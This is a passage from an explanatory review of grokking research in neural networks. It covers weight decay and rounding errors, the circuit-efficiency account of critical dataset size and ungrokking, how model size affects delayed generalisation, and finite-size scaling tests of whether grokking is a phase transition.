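Later work shows that rounding errors can distort training as well as stop it. When the right answer's contribution rounds to zero, it no longer cancels the small contributions of the wrong answers. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) argues that the leftover updates push in a consistent direction and cause the sudden spikes in loss known as slingshots. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may save some networks from complete collapse and let them grok without weight decay. This might explain the original division run, but nobody has shown that it does.

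Rounding also affected one of the held-norm results. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* repeated two of those runs with 64-bit numbers. At 1.15 times the usual norm, the networks grokked after about 12,000 steps in both formats. At 1.25 times, the 32-bit network grokked after 25,400 steps, while the 64-bit network had not grokked after 60,000. In the 32-bit run, 31% of examples showed softmax collapse. The exponential relationship is therefore reliable up to 1.15, but some of the grokking at larger norms may result from 32-bit rounding.

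Weight decay also does not always protect a network from rounding errors. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1, and the standard loss still failed at a limit set by the number format. A corrected version of the loss removed that failure at 16, 32 and 64 bits.

In November 2026, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher also compared the three levels of precision in *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, a study mainly about energy use. They trained networks on modular addition and on MNIST, and applied a method they call Orthograd at different times. Applying it at passes 50, 100 and 150 did not produce grokking within 500 passes. When they applied it at a random point after pass 5,000, the networks grokked between 39 and 77 passes later on average, and precision had no consistent effect.

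Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher's experiment does not support their general conclusion that grokking cannot occur early in training. They describe Orthograd as adding large constants to the loss, whereas ⊥Grad removes part of each update. Adding a constant should not affect the updates except through numerical errors. The early runs were also short, and each late result is an average of only three runs.

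### Cause, route or control on speed?

Grokking can happen without weight decay. Networks have done it on modular addition with squared-error loss, on several tasks with StableMax, and on QM9 with enlarged initial weights. Even with an ordinary classifier loss, a fifth of Ootani's small transformers grokked without weight decay.

Without weight decay, networks trained with cross-entropy on limited data often fail to grok within the time allowed. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), all the networks that fitted addition modulo 31 with some weight decay grokked, and none of the five without it did within 15,000 passes. The paper also argues against a simple threshold on the weight norm, because the part of the weights that has no effect on the training answers was larger in some networks that grokked than in some that only memorised under other learning rules.

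The evidence best supports the view that weight decay is one of several routes to generalisation and strongly affects how quickly a network generalises by that route. It keeps the network changing after the training loss has almost vanished, by shrinking the weights and leaving a small error. Other methods can do this too. The *Omnigrok* formula is a good approximation for weak weight decay in some networks, but its critical norm is a typical value at grokking, not a requirement for it. Regularisation may also limit how well a network can eventually perform. In the mathematical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the network can reach a given level of held-out performance.

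It is less clear whether a network needs weight decay after it has generalised. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) removed weight decay from a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task, and accuracy fell by only 0.009. The study concludes that weight decay drives the network's later compression, not generalisation itself. However, removing weight decay after grokking can only show whether it maintains generalisation, not whether it helped produce it.

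Other networks have lost the ability to generalise. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), a feed-forward network grokked without weight decay while its norm kept rising, but its held-out accuracy later collapsed. With a weight decay of 0.01 and otherwise identical settings, the accuracy stayed at its peak. But weight decay does not guarantee this stability. Verma trained 20 transformers for 20,000 passes with weight decays between 0.1 and 2.0, and only 16 still generalised at the end, including all five with the weakest weight decay.

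## How much training data does generalisation need?

Weight decay favours small weights, but the smallest weights that fit the training examples do not always generalise. With only five examples, a network may need smaller weights to memorise the answers than to learn modular addition. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) uses this idea to explain grokking, and predicts a critical dataset size below which even a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising.

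### Two circuits in one network

They use "circuit" to mean any internal mechanism that turns an input into scores for the possible answers. A memorising circuit is right only on the training examples, while a generalising circuit is also right on the other examples. Both can operate in the same network at once.

A network that has fitted its training examples can still lower its loss by scaling up its scores, but this usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with a small weight norm. Strengthening an efficient circuit lowers the loss as much as strengthening a less efficient one, but with a smaller penalty, so training gradually shifts weight towards the efficient circuit.

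On this account, a network groks if the task has a generalising circuit, if that circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, and if the network learns it more slowly. In one transformer learning addition modulo 113, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. By step 1,500, the generalising circuit gave the right answer a higher score than the memorising circuit did. Held-out loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both circuits' scores rose while the norm fell, so training was making the circuits more efficient as well as moving weight between them. These scores are rough because they attribute everything that resembles the angle method to the generalising circuit and the rest to memorisation.

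### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check that these conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues replaced the network with two fixed tables of answers. The generalising table is right everywhere. The memorising table is right on the training examples and confidently wrong on the held-out ones. Training changes only the strength of each table:

scores = w_G · (generalising table) + w_M · (memorising table)

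Each strength is the product of two trainable numbers. One starts at zero, and the starting value of the other determines how fast the strength grows (1 for fast, 0.005 for slow). A table with strength w has a weight norm of w^(1/κ) · P, where κ is 1.2 and P is the norm at strength 1. A lower P therefore means a more efficient circuit.

| P, generalising | P, memorising | Speed of the generalising table | Result |
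|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | slow | held-out loss falls late (grokking) |
| 4 | 2 | slow | held-out loss stays high |
| 1 | 2 | same as memorising | held-out loss falls with training loss |

In the run that grokked, the generalising table gained little strength until about step 2,500. It then displaced the memorising table, and the total norm fell. The group did not simulate a task without a generalising circuit, but the formula implies that only the memorising table would remain, which is wrong on every held-out example.

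The model also shows how the two circuits share the work at the end of training. If κ is below 2, the strengths that minimise the loss are proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

With κ = 1.2 the exponent is −3, so a circuit that needs half the parameter norm to produce the same logits ends up eight times as strong as the other, which never quite disappears. If κ is 2 or more, only the more efficient circuit remains.

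The simulation has the differences in speed and efficiency built in. Varma and colleagues use the amount of training data to explain the difference in efficiency, but they don't explain why generalising circuits develop more slowly.

### Where the costs cross

When a training example is added, a generalising circuit can keep the same weight norm because it already gives the right answer, but a memorising circuit has to change to store the example and so needs a larger norm to produce the same scores. Memorising needs a smaller norm than generalising for very small datasets, but the norm it needs grows with nearly every added example. The critical dataset size is where the two norms are equal.

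Suppose memorising adds 1 to the squared weight norm for each example, while generalising adds 1,000 regardless of the number of examples. The critical size is then 1,000 examples, above which generalising requires a smaller norm than memorising. Doubling weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same. Stronger weight decay should therefore change how fast a network groks but not how much data it needs. A small task's full table might contain fewer examples than the critical size.

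Varma and colleagues measured the parameter norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to reach a given score on addition modulo 113. They trained on random answers to get networks that could only memorise, and on large datasets to get networks that almost purely generalised. The norm needed rose with the number of examples for the memorising networks but not for the generalising ones. Both norms varied considerably between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a lower norm than some generalising ones. The number of examples at which the two norms are equal therefore differs between runs.

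### Losing generalisation, or reaching only part of it

The most striking prediction is ungrokking. The group trained transformers on the full table of 12,769 examples until they generalised, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten seeds each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy collapsed on the smallest subsets. At 800 to 1,000 examples, some runs settled at around 70% test accuracy. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as predicted. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, involving modular arithmetic and permutations, and for most of them the threshold did not depend on weight decay.

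The network lost its solution without training on any new data, although the remaining examples were all consistent with that solution. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when a network trains on new data and loses an old task. On the efficiency account, the network lost the solution because it had become less efficient than memorising the remaining examples. This does not explain the collapse in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, which occurred without weight decay and on an unchanged dataset, after about ten million steps.

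Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. If they then share the work, test accuracy should rise late and only partway, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory doesn't guarantee this, because one circuit might instead take over completely. They looked for semi-grokking by training 200 transformers from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six clearly showed it at the end of training, and one of these reached a test accuracy of 83%.

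Some of these plateaus were temporary. One network trained on 1,532 examples, 12% of the table, rose to about 55% after 8 million passes through the data and stayed there for another 10 million before reaching 100%. The group suspects that it had learned a more efficient generalising circuit, and that many of the other semi-grokked runs would also have generalised fully with more training. If so, much semi-grokking is a temporary stage before full generalisation rather than a final balance between two circuits.

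*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also reports semi-grokking, across a range of about 1,000 examples near each network's critical size. But its accuracies are averages over 11 seeds, so an average of 50% could mean that every run half-generalised, or that half the runs generalised and the others failed.

### More than one threshold

Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept". Networks that started from a generalising solution still had about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 for the same accuracy. The threshold therefore depends on where training starts. At small dataset sizes, networks that started from a generalising solution also reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the latter's failure to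 generalise does not show that memorising gave the lowest loss.

Limited training time raises the apparent threshold further. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107 and found no grokking with 25% of the table or less. They describe generalisation below this point as impossible, but their runs lasted at most 30,000 passes, and the network that eventually generalised from 12% of a similar table took 18 million passes. The 25% figure is better understood as the amount of data needed to generalise within an ordinary training run.

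Singh and colleagues also found a way to make a network generalise from less data than this. They first trained a "teacher" network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked. They then trained a "student" on 20% of the modulo 107 table, teaching it to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the right answers. The student generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while its weight norm was rising. They present this as evidence against explanations based on the weight norm. Like earlier experiments, it shows that networks can generalise without a falling norm. However, the efficiency account covers networks that learn from the answers alone, with weight decay. The teacher's probabilities carry extra information about the operation, so the student had more information than 20% of the table provides.

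### Larger tables and more answers

In modular addition, a larger modulus requires more training examples but a smaller share of the addition table. Yuandong Tian proved that a number of random examples proportional to M log M, where M is the modulus, is enough to preserve the features that generalise. The table has M² entries, so the required fraction falls roughly as (log M)/M. Tian's experiments closely matched this prediction.

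Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured a slower decline in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*. For each of four moduli, they looked for the smallest training fraction at which all five seeds reached perfect held-out accuracy within 80,000 updates. The last column below shows the fraction the M log M rule would give, scaled from the measured value at modulus 47.

| Modulus | Fraction needed | Examples needed | Fraction by the M log M rule |
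|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.33 | 728 | 0.33 |
| 79 | 0.25 | 1,560 | 0.22 |
| 113 | 0.23 | 2,936 | 0.17 |
| 211 | 0.20 | 8,904 | 0.10 |

The two results may be compatible. Gu and colleagues required every seed to succeed by a deadline, which can raise the measured threshold. They also caution that four points are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

Ootani changed the modulus while keeping the number of possible inputs the same. A small transformer received four digits, which gives 10,000 possible inputs, and had to calculate either ab + cd or (a + b)(c + d). With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs generalised modulo 8 on both formulas, but modulo 10 only four of ten did on the first formula and three of ten on the second. With 3,000 examples, at least nine of ten runs generalised in every case. Ootani concludes that the amount of training data needed depends mainly on the number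 of distinct answers and much less on the formula. But a smaller modulus also makes some inputs interchangeable. Modulo 8, the digits 8 and 9 behave like 0 and 1, so one training example can also give the answer to other inputs. The smaller modulus also did worse in a task with three digits and 30% of the data, where none of ten runs generalised modulo 5 and all ten did modulo 6.

### Too little information, or too cheap to memorise?

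The effective theory of Liu and colleagues has its own critical size (about 40% of the sums for the numbers 0 to 9), below which the training examples leave the representation undetermined. Below Varma and colleagues' threshold, the examples may determine the pattern perfectly well, but memorising them is cheaper. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Question | Efficiency account | Representation account |
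|---|---|---|
| Does the strength of weight decay move the threshold? | no | no |
| Can the network's architecture move it? | yes | no |
| Does a network that has generalised lose this ability on too small a subset? | yes | no |
| Does it matter which examples are in the training set? | only if it changes the cost of memorising | yes |

The independence from weight decay that Varma and colleagues confirmed therefore does not help to distinguish the accounts. Ungrokking is more informative. Evenly spaced embeddings satisfy the equations from any subset of the examples. In the effective theory, a network that already has such embeddings has an effective loss of zero, so removing examples would not change it. Any distortions in its embeddings would persist without growing. Real networks did change, so something outside that theory, such as weight decay, was pushing them away from the general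 solution.

A rough count also suggests that those networks had enough information. A learner that knew the table was addition modulo 113 with all the symbols renamed would have to identify 113 inputs and 113 outputs, or 226 unknowns, and each example would supply one equation. The 800 examples at which networks were already losing accuracy supply more than three times as many equations as unknowns. The network that stayed at 55% for 10 million passes is further evidence, because it later reached 100% with the same examples.

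The parallelogram equations can't determine how much training data modular addition needs, because they would give different numbers the same embedding. Modulo 2, for example, 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have the same answer, so the equation is 2E(0) = 2E(1) and the two numbers become indistinguishable. The 40% threshold for ordinary addition therefore can't be compared directly with the thresholds for transformers.

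Varying the architecture would be a more direct test. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, the amount of data needed to generalise depended on the size of the network, which favours the efficiency account unless the networks that needed more data were slower to learn. The choice of examples is weaker evidence, because both accounts could explain its effect. Tian and colleagues' networks failed when a + b and b + a were always both in the training set or both in the test set. This fits the representation account, because such a training set contains fewer different sums. But Varma and colleagues note that some memorising circuits treat a + b and b + a as one fact, and these circuits can also memorise the paired training set more efficiently.

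Gu and colleagues' results support the efficiency account without ruling out the other account. They consider all the networks with one hidden layer that fit the visible entries by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weight norm. For modular addition with any fixed fraction of the table visible, they prove that every such network gets almost all the hidden entries right once the table is large enough. They construct a low-norm network that uses the angle method, then show that a network with a norm this low is very unlikely to fit the visible entries while getting many hidden ones wrong. But a fixed fraction of a very large table contains far more than enough information to determine the representation, so both accounts predict success. The theorem describes only the ideal end of training and doesn't address the delay before generalisation.

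They also studied random Latin squares, tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in a modular addition table. They prove that no learning method can reliably fill in a fixed share of the hidden entries when these random tables are large. In a related experiment with 97 symbols and 30% of the table visible, all 24 networks trained on randomly generated Latin squares memorised their examples and had a final held-out accuracy below 0.14%. All 30 networks trained on addition tables with renamed symbols generalised. Both accounts again predict this difference, since a random table has no simple general rule and its visible entries do not determine the rest.

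Networks generalised only partially on some mixed tables because the visible entries determined only part of the answer, not because circuits competed. One table with 64 symbols combined a simple two-way rule with a random table of 32 symbols. With about 30% of the entries visible, networks typically got the two-way part right on 98% of held-out examples but the full answer on only 0.3%. In semi-grokking, a network can generalise only partially even when the data is sufficient to determine the whole answer.

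A model can need enough data both to determine the general pattern and to make memorising less efficient than learning that pattern. Missing information seems to be the main limit in Liu and colleagues' toy model, which has one number per symbol, while the relative efficiency of memorising seems to matter more in transformers learning modular addition. However, the efficiency account does not explain why the delay grows so steeply as data become scarce, which Varma and colleagues list as an open puzzle. The effective theory may explain this, at least for the toy model, because its grokking rate falls as the data shrink and is zero below the threshold.

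## How does the number of parameters affect grokking?

Small networks need more training data to generalise than large ones, at least within the training times tried so far. Yufei Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua University measured this in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* by training one-layer transformers of different widths on addition modulo 113. The width, or hidden size, is the length of the vectors passed between the network's components, and the number of parameters grows roughly with its square. Networks with a width of 64 reached almost perfect held-out accuracy with about 3,000 training examples, just under a quarter of the possible sums, while networks with a width of 32 needed about 4,000.

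Larger networks can also memorise more. To measure memorisation capacity, Huang and colleagues assigned random answers to all 12,769 problems, so that there was no rule to learn, and counted how many answers each network could reproduce. The number rose with width and hardly varied between seeds.

### Four zones and double descent

On a chart of network size against number of training examples, memorisation capacity is therefore a rising curve and the critical dataset size a falling one. The curves cross, and Huang and colleagues use them to mark out four zones:

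| Zone | Number of training examples | What the network does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | more than it can memorise | memorises some, then begins to generalise | width 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | below both curves | memorises everything and never generalises | width 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | close to the critical size | memorises everything, then generalises partly | width 32, 3,000 examples |
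| Grokking | above the critical size but within capacity | memorises everything, then generalises | width 64, 3,000 examples |

"Ungrokking" here covers networks that only ever memorise, whereas Varma and colleagues use it for networks that lose an ability to generalise.

Progression and grokking can look alike on a chart of held-out accuracy, but they have different causes. In progression, the network can't memorise all its examples, so its training loss is still high, and learning the rule lowers it. Training accuracy, held-out accuracy and the weight norm then rise together. In grokking, the training loss is already close to zero, and the norm falls as the network moves to the more efficient circuit. Progression is also less reliable, since only some of the five seeds Huang and colleagues tried showed it clearly.

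The chart offers an explanation of double descent, in which held-out error falls as networks get larger, rises as they become able to overfit, and falls again as they grow past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) reports that, by its measure, larger image classifiers did not necessarily compute more complex functions on unseen examples. This makes the second fall less surprising, because it suggests that adding parameters doesn't always make the solution more complicated.

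When the number of training examples is well below the point where the two curves cross, networks pass through progression, ungrokking, semi-grokking and grokking as they get larger, so held-out accuracy rises, falls and rises again. With more examples than at the crossing point, they go straight from progression to grokking and accuracy never dips. The experiments matched this. With 2,600 examples, accuracy dropped to zero for widths of 24 to 40. With 3,000, there was a smaller dip between widths of 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 there was none.

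Huang and colleagues then tried to deepen the dip by making the rule harder to learn. They kept 3,000 examples but changed the task to (a + b)² modulo 113, and networks with a width of 24 now had a held-out accuracy of zero. This matched their prediction, but the harder rule may not be the only reason. Squares modulo 113 take only 57 different values, so memorising an answer requires about 5.8 bits of information instead of 6.8, which would also push networks towards ungrokking.

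Double descent can also occur during a single training run. In experiments by Chou and colleagues, it appeared when 10% or 20% of the training labels were wrong and disappeared when all were correct. Grokking on arithmetic can occur without wrong labels, so the two patterns don't always arise under the same conditions.

### Adding a task that can only be memorised

Large language models have to memorise many unrelated facts while learning general skills. Huang and colleagues imitated this by mixing 3,000 ordinary addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. They tested networks ranging from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024. The networks generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than networks trained on addition alone.

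In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on addition was near zero for small networks and rose sharply above a certain size. They compare this to emergent abilities, skills that small language models lack and larger ones have. They suggest that a small model uses its capacity to memorise, and only a much larger one has enough left to learn general rules. They acknowledge that their experiments cover only algorithmic tasks.

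A network can memorise wrong answers and still generalise well. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a feed-forward network with only about 145,000 parameters on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without regularisation, the network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all the held-out problems right. It used different neurons to memorise and to generalise. Removing the neurons with the least periodic weights made it reproduce fewer of the wrong answers but left held-out accuracy high. With strong weight decay, the network gave the correct answers to the mislabelled examples instead of memorising the wrong ones, so its held-out accuracy was higher than its training accuracy.

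The size of the jump also depends on how researchers summarise their runs. Huang and colleagues trained three networks at each setting and reported the best. If 20% of networks of a given size generalise, the best of three will generalise about half the time, and if 5% do, it will generalise 14% of the time. The 1,570-fold figure therefore doesn't show where generalising becomes possible or where it becomes typical.

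Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that many apparent jumps arise in this way. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer additions than in the training data. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size, but the most common result changed suddenly. They did find a minimum size for success, well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

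In language models, the bottleneck may be learning the right attention patterns rather than capacity. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. Skills such as repeating a sequence appeared suddenly, at different times for different seeds and earlier on average in larger models. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of a model that had just learned a skill into its previous saved version, that version gained most of the skill, although the rest of it was unchanged.

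Competition for capacity can still produce sharp thresholds in language models, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text, and models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographies. They attribute this to limited capacity, which a model uses first to store whatever lowers its loss most. Huang and colleagues' networks, however, failed to learn a rule rather than to memorise facts.

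### Which process finishes first?

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had already proposed that grokking and double descent both come from differences in how quickly a network learns different patterns. In their model, the network learns some patterns that generalise badly quickly and others that generalise well slowly, and it eventually relies on the slower ones. Double descent also involves a pattern that is learned quickly and generalises well. A small example in the original division task is that 0 divided by any other number is 0. Networks learn this early, which briefly lifts held-out accuracy above chance before memorisation lowers it on the other problems.

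Davies and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on division modulo 97. After 400,000 steps, some networks had fitted the training examples without generalising, while larger ones had also generalised. They call this model-wise grokking. Their model of learning can reproduce this pattern, but only with learning speeds chosen by hand, so it can't predict the network size at which a delay begins.

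Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how quickly networks of different sizes generalise and memorise. They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for each of ten prime moduli from 97 to 139, usually with ten seeds per size. The time to generalise is the number of passes through the data before held-out accuracy reaches 99%. The time to memorise is the number of passes a network of the same size needs to reach 99% training accuracy on the same number of examples with random answers.

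They first estimated how much the networks could store, adapting a method developed for GPT-style language models. For a set of random answers,

bits stored = sum over examples of [log₂ V + log₂(probability given to the right answer)]

where V is the number of symbols. Uniform guessing scores zero, and a network that is certain of every answer scores log₂ V bits per example. The maximum rose by about 0.785 bits for each additional parameter. The training half of the division table modulo 113 has 6,328 examples at 6.8 bits each, or about 43,000 bits, so a network should need about 55,000 parameters to memorise it.

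The time to memorise depended mainly on how full the network was:

passes to memorise ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1 f)

where f is the information in the training answers divided by the network's estimated capacity. At f = 0.5, the formula gives about 3,100 passes. Doubling the number of parameters halves f and cuts this to about 190. The real times are longer for nearly full networks, because the formula leaves out runs that didn't finish. In an extended test at f = 0.49, two networks took more than 10,000 passes, about four times the formula's figure.

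As networks grow, the time to memorise falls more steeply than the time to generalise, so generalising takes less time than memorising in small networks and more time in larger ones. Song and Ye compared the size at which the two times cross with the size at which grokking begins, defined as the size at which all ten seeds fit the training examples before they generalise. Across ten moduli, these two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, and the crossing size predicted the start of grokking better than capacity alone.

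But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the one where the two times cross. This may be because random answers take longer to fit than real arithmetic, so the random-answer test overestimates how long memorising takes. The gap varied with the settings and the task, and was about 60% for addition and multiplication. Tests with different depths and initialisation scales were inconclusive because few had both a measurable crossing and a clear start of grokking.

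The strong correlation is also not an independent forecast, because Song and Ye took both the time to generalise and the delay from the same held-out accuracy curves, using thresholds of 99% and 98%. Many of the delays were also short. In a set of networks they retrained as a check, the shortest delay at each size was at most 16 passes, or about 300 steps. Liu and colleagues, who required a gap of 1,000 steps, would have classified those runs as comprehension.

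### A modulus beyond which grokking fades

Larger moduli give the network more answers to memorise, so grokking should begin at larger sizes. Song and Ye asked whether it would eventually stop altogether. They fitted two formulas to the results for moduli up to 139:

passes to generalise ≈ 8.0 × 10⁸ · p^(−0.45) · P^(−1.11)

passes to memorise ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5 f)

where p is the modulus and P the number of parameters. The memorisation formula has different constants from the earlier one because they fitted it to a narrower set of networks, mostly with less spare capacity. The formulas give these times:

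| Modulus | Width | Parameters | Passes to memorise | Passes to generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 64 | 146,000 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 113 | 128 | 554,000 | 14 | 40 |
| 197 | 128 | 576,000 | 460 | 30 |
| 197 | 256 | 2.2 million | 11 | 7 |
| 197 | 512 | 8.6 million | 4 | 2 |

At modulus 113, memorising becomes faster than generalising somewhere between the two widths. At modulus 197, memorising nearly matches the speed of generalising but never exceeds it, because a network large enough to memorise the bigger table quickly also generalises within a few passes. The formulas give a boundary at a modulus of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), above which no network size should grok consistently.

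When Song and Ye tested larger primes, the range of sizes with consistent grokking shrank as predicted, but it didn't disappear at 168. They found three such sizes modulo 173 and one each modulo 181 and 191, but none modulo 193, 197 or 199. At every size tested for those last three primes, at least one of the ten seeds had no delay, though at one size modulo 197, eight of the ten still had delays of one or two passes.

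The explanation for the boundary is less well supported than the trend. The formulas place the boundary at f = 0.07, well outside the range used to fit the memorisation formula. When Song and Ye measured both times directly for the primes from 173 to 197, the curves crossed, although the formulas had predicted they wouldn't.

A more convincing test kept the modulus at 197 and reduced the amount of training data. With 40% of the table used for training, consistent grokking returned at about 760,000 parameters. With 25%, it began at about 107,000. Tian and colleagues also brought grokking back on large tables, but by making the task easier.

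*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also finds shorter delays at larger moduli, with the average delay falling by almost three quarters as the modulus rose from 53 to 127. The number of examples rises with the modulus, so this result alone can't show which of the two shortens the delay. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) separates them by keeping the modulus at 31 and adding examples. The delay stayed within about a third of the value expected for that modulus, while a prediction based on the number of examples was wrong by a factor of two to four. The amount of data may therefore help determine whether a delay occurs at all, as in the tests modulo 197, but not how long it lasts.

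### Enough capacity, but no delay

Song and Ye found that networks don't start to grok as soon as they are large enough to memorise their training data, so capacity alone doesn't determine when grokking begins. Modulo 107, the estimated number of parameters needed to memorise the training half is about 49,000. At a width of 62, or about 137,000 parameters, at least one seed still generalised without any delay. All ten seeds had a delay at a width of 64.

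This can happen because a network with barely enough capacity to store every answer takes extremely long to memorise them all. Modulo 113, networks had still not memorised random answers that filled 56% or 60% of their estimated capacity after 30,000 passes through the data. On actual division problems, a network of that size can learn the rule long before it could have memorised the table.

Part of the effect may come from how Song and Ye measured accuracy. They measured training accuracy while dropout switched off random units, but held-out accuracy with all units working. When the answers were random, measuring training accuracy without dropout made memorisation appear two to fourteen times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some narrow networks that seemed to generalise at once may therefore have fitted their training examples first.

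Even so, the result means that the grokking zone in Huang and colleagues' chart should not begin at the capacity curve, because some networks above the size it marks still generalise without a delay. Their falling curve, which seemed to favour the efficiency account, may also partly reflect larger networks generalising faster. By Song and Ye's formula, doubling the number of parameters roughly halves the time to generalise, so some of the small networks may have needed more training rather than more data.

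A shortage of capacity also doesn't easily explain the 1,570-fold increase in the model size needed in the mixed-task experiment. Memorising 3,000 addition answers and 6,000 random ones takes about 61,000 bits, or roughly 78,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. A one-layer transformer of width 64 has around 60,000 parameters, so one 1,570 times larger has around 100 million, more than a thousand times as many as memorising requires. Doubling the number of random answers also had little effect on the size needed, although memorising them should have taken much more capacity.

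Interference between the two tasks is a more likely explanation. Huang and colleagues divided the feed-forward layer into one part for addition and another for the random answers, and networks then generalised at a much smaller size. Song and Ye's account doesn't yet cover this case, because they measured memorising and generalising in separate runs and left out how one affects the other.

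## Is grokking a phase transition in the physicist's sense?

Many researchers call grokking a phase transition because held-out accuracy can jump after a small change in the data or a short stretch of training. Physicists use the term more strictly. They look at how the curve changes as the system grows, so they would not accept a steep curve from one network as evidence.

### What counts as a phase transition

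In a finite system, every measured quantity changes smoothly, though sometimes very steeply. A true break can appear only in the limit of infinite size. Physicists therefore measure systems of several sizes and look for a trend as size increases, a method called finite-size scaling.

The method needs a size variable, such as the number of atoms, that enlarges the system without changing what kind of system it is. It also needs an order parameter, a measured quantity whose value differs between phases, such as the density of water or the magnetisation of iron. As the experimenter varies a control parameter, such as temperature, the order parameter should change more steeply in larger systems, and near the same point in each. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter fluctuates, should peak near that point, and the peak should keep growing with system size.

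Water vapour compressed by a piston goes through a first-order transition. Droplets form, and liquid and vapour coexist at very different densities until all the vapour has condensed. When iron is heated, its magnetisation falls to zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous. Honey thickens as it cools without any transition, in what physicists call a smooth crossover, and a larger jar would not make the change sharper.

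| | First-order transition | Continuous transition | Smooth crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter in an infinite system | jumps | has a kink but no jump | changes smoothly |
| Peak susceptibility as the system grows | keeps growing | keeps growing | levels off |
| Repeated measurements at the border | two separate groups | one broad group | one group |

In studies of grokking, the control parameter can be either a training setting or training time. An experiment that varies a setting compares the networks' final states. It can show that the border between memorising and generalising is sharp, but it can't explain why generalisation comes late.

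### A test on modular addition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied finite-size scaling to modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They treated the modulus p as the system's size and the training fraction as the control parameter. They used the same two-layer transformer design throughout, because changing its width would have changed the kind of system. The main experiment covered 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination.

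The order parameter describes the network's representation instead of its accuracy. For held-out examples, the group took the vectors that the network computes just before its output and measured how much of their variation lies along each direction. The spectral head–tail contrast compares the five largest directions with all the others:

m = ln(share of the top five / share of the rest)

If the top five directions carry half of the variation, m is 0, and if they carry 80%, it is about 1.4. Using the top three led to the same conclusion, but using the top ten made the two kinds of network harder to tell apart.

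As p increased, m rose more steeply with the training fraction. To locate the border, Bi and colleagues calculated a quantity modelled on the Binder cumulant, a standard tool for finding transitions:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets stand for averages over the 50 seeds. U equals 2/3 if every run has the same m, and falls as m varies more between runs. At a transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at one point. In the main experiment, they crossed near a training fraction of 0.390, with a spread of 0.057. In a second experiment, with six moduli from 149 to 397 and training fractions from 0.36 to 0.46, they crossed at 0.418, with a spread of 0.019. Both estimates exclude crossings outside the main cluster.

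The group then checked whether the peak susceptibility, calculated from the variance of m between seeds, kept growing with p. They fitted the peaks with a power of p, which grows without limit, and with 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off as in a crossover. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Both formulas have two parameters, so only accuracy affected the comparison. The power law scored better by 11.4 points in the main experiment and 16.8 in the second. Under the published AIC formula, with one peak per modulus, these differences mean that the crossover curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the main experiment and 16 times in the second.

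This is good evidence against that crossover curve, but other curves might level off later, since the largest modulus is less than eight times the smallest. The contrast m also has no upper limit. If it rises with p in generalising networks, the gap between successful and failed runs would widen, and that alone would raise the variance.

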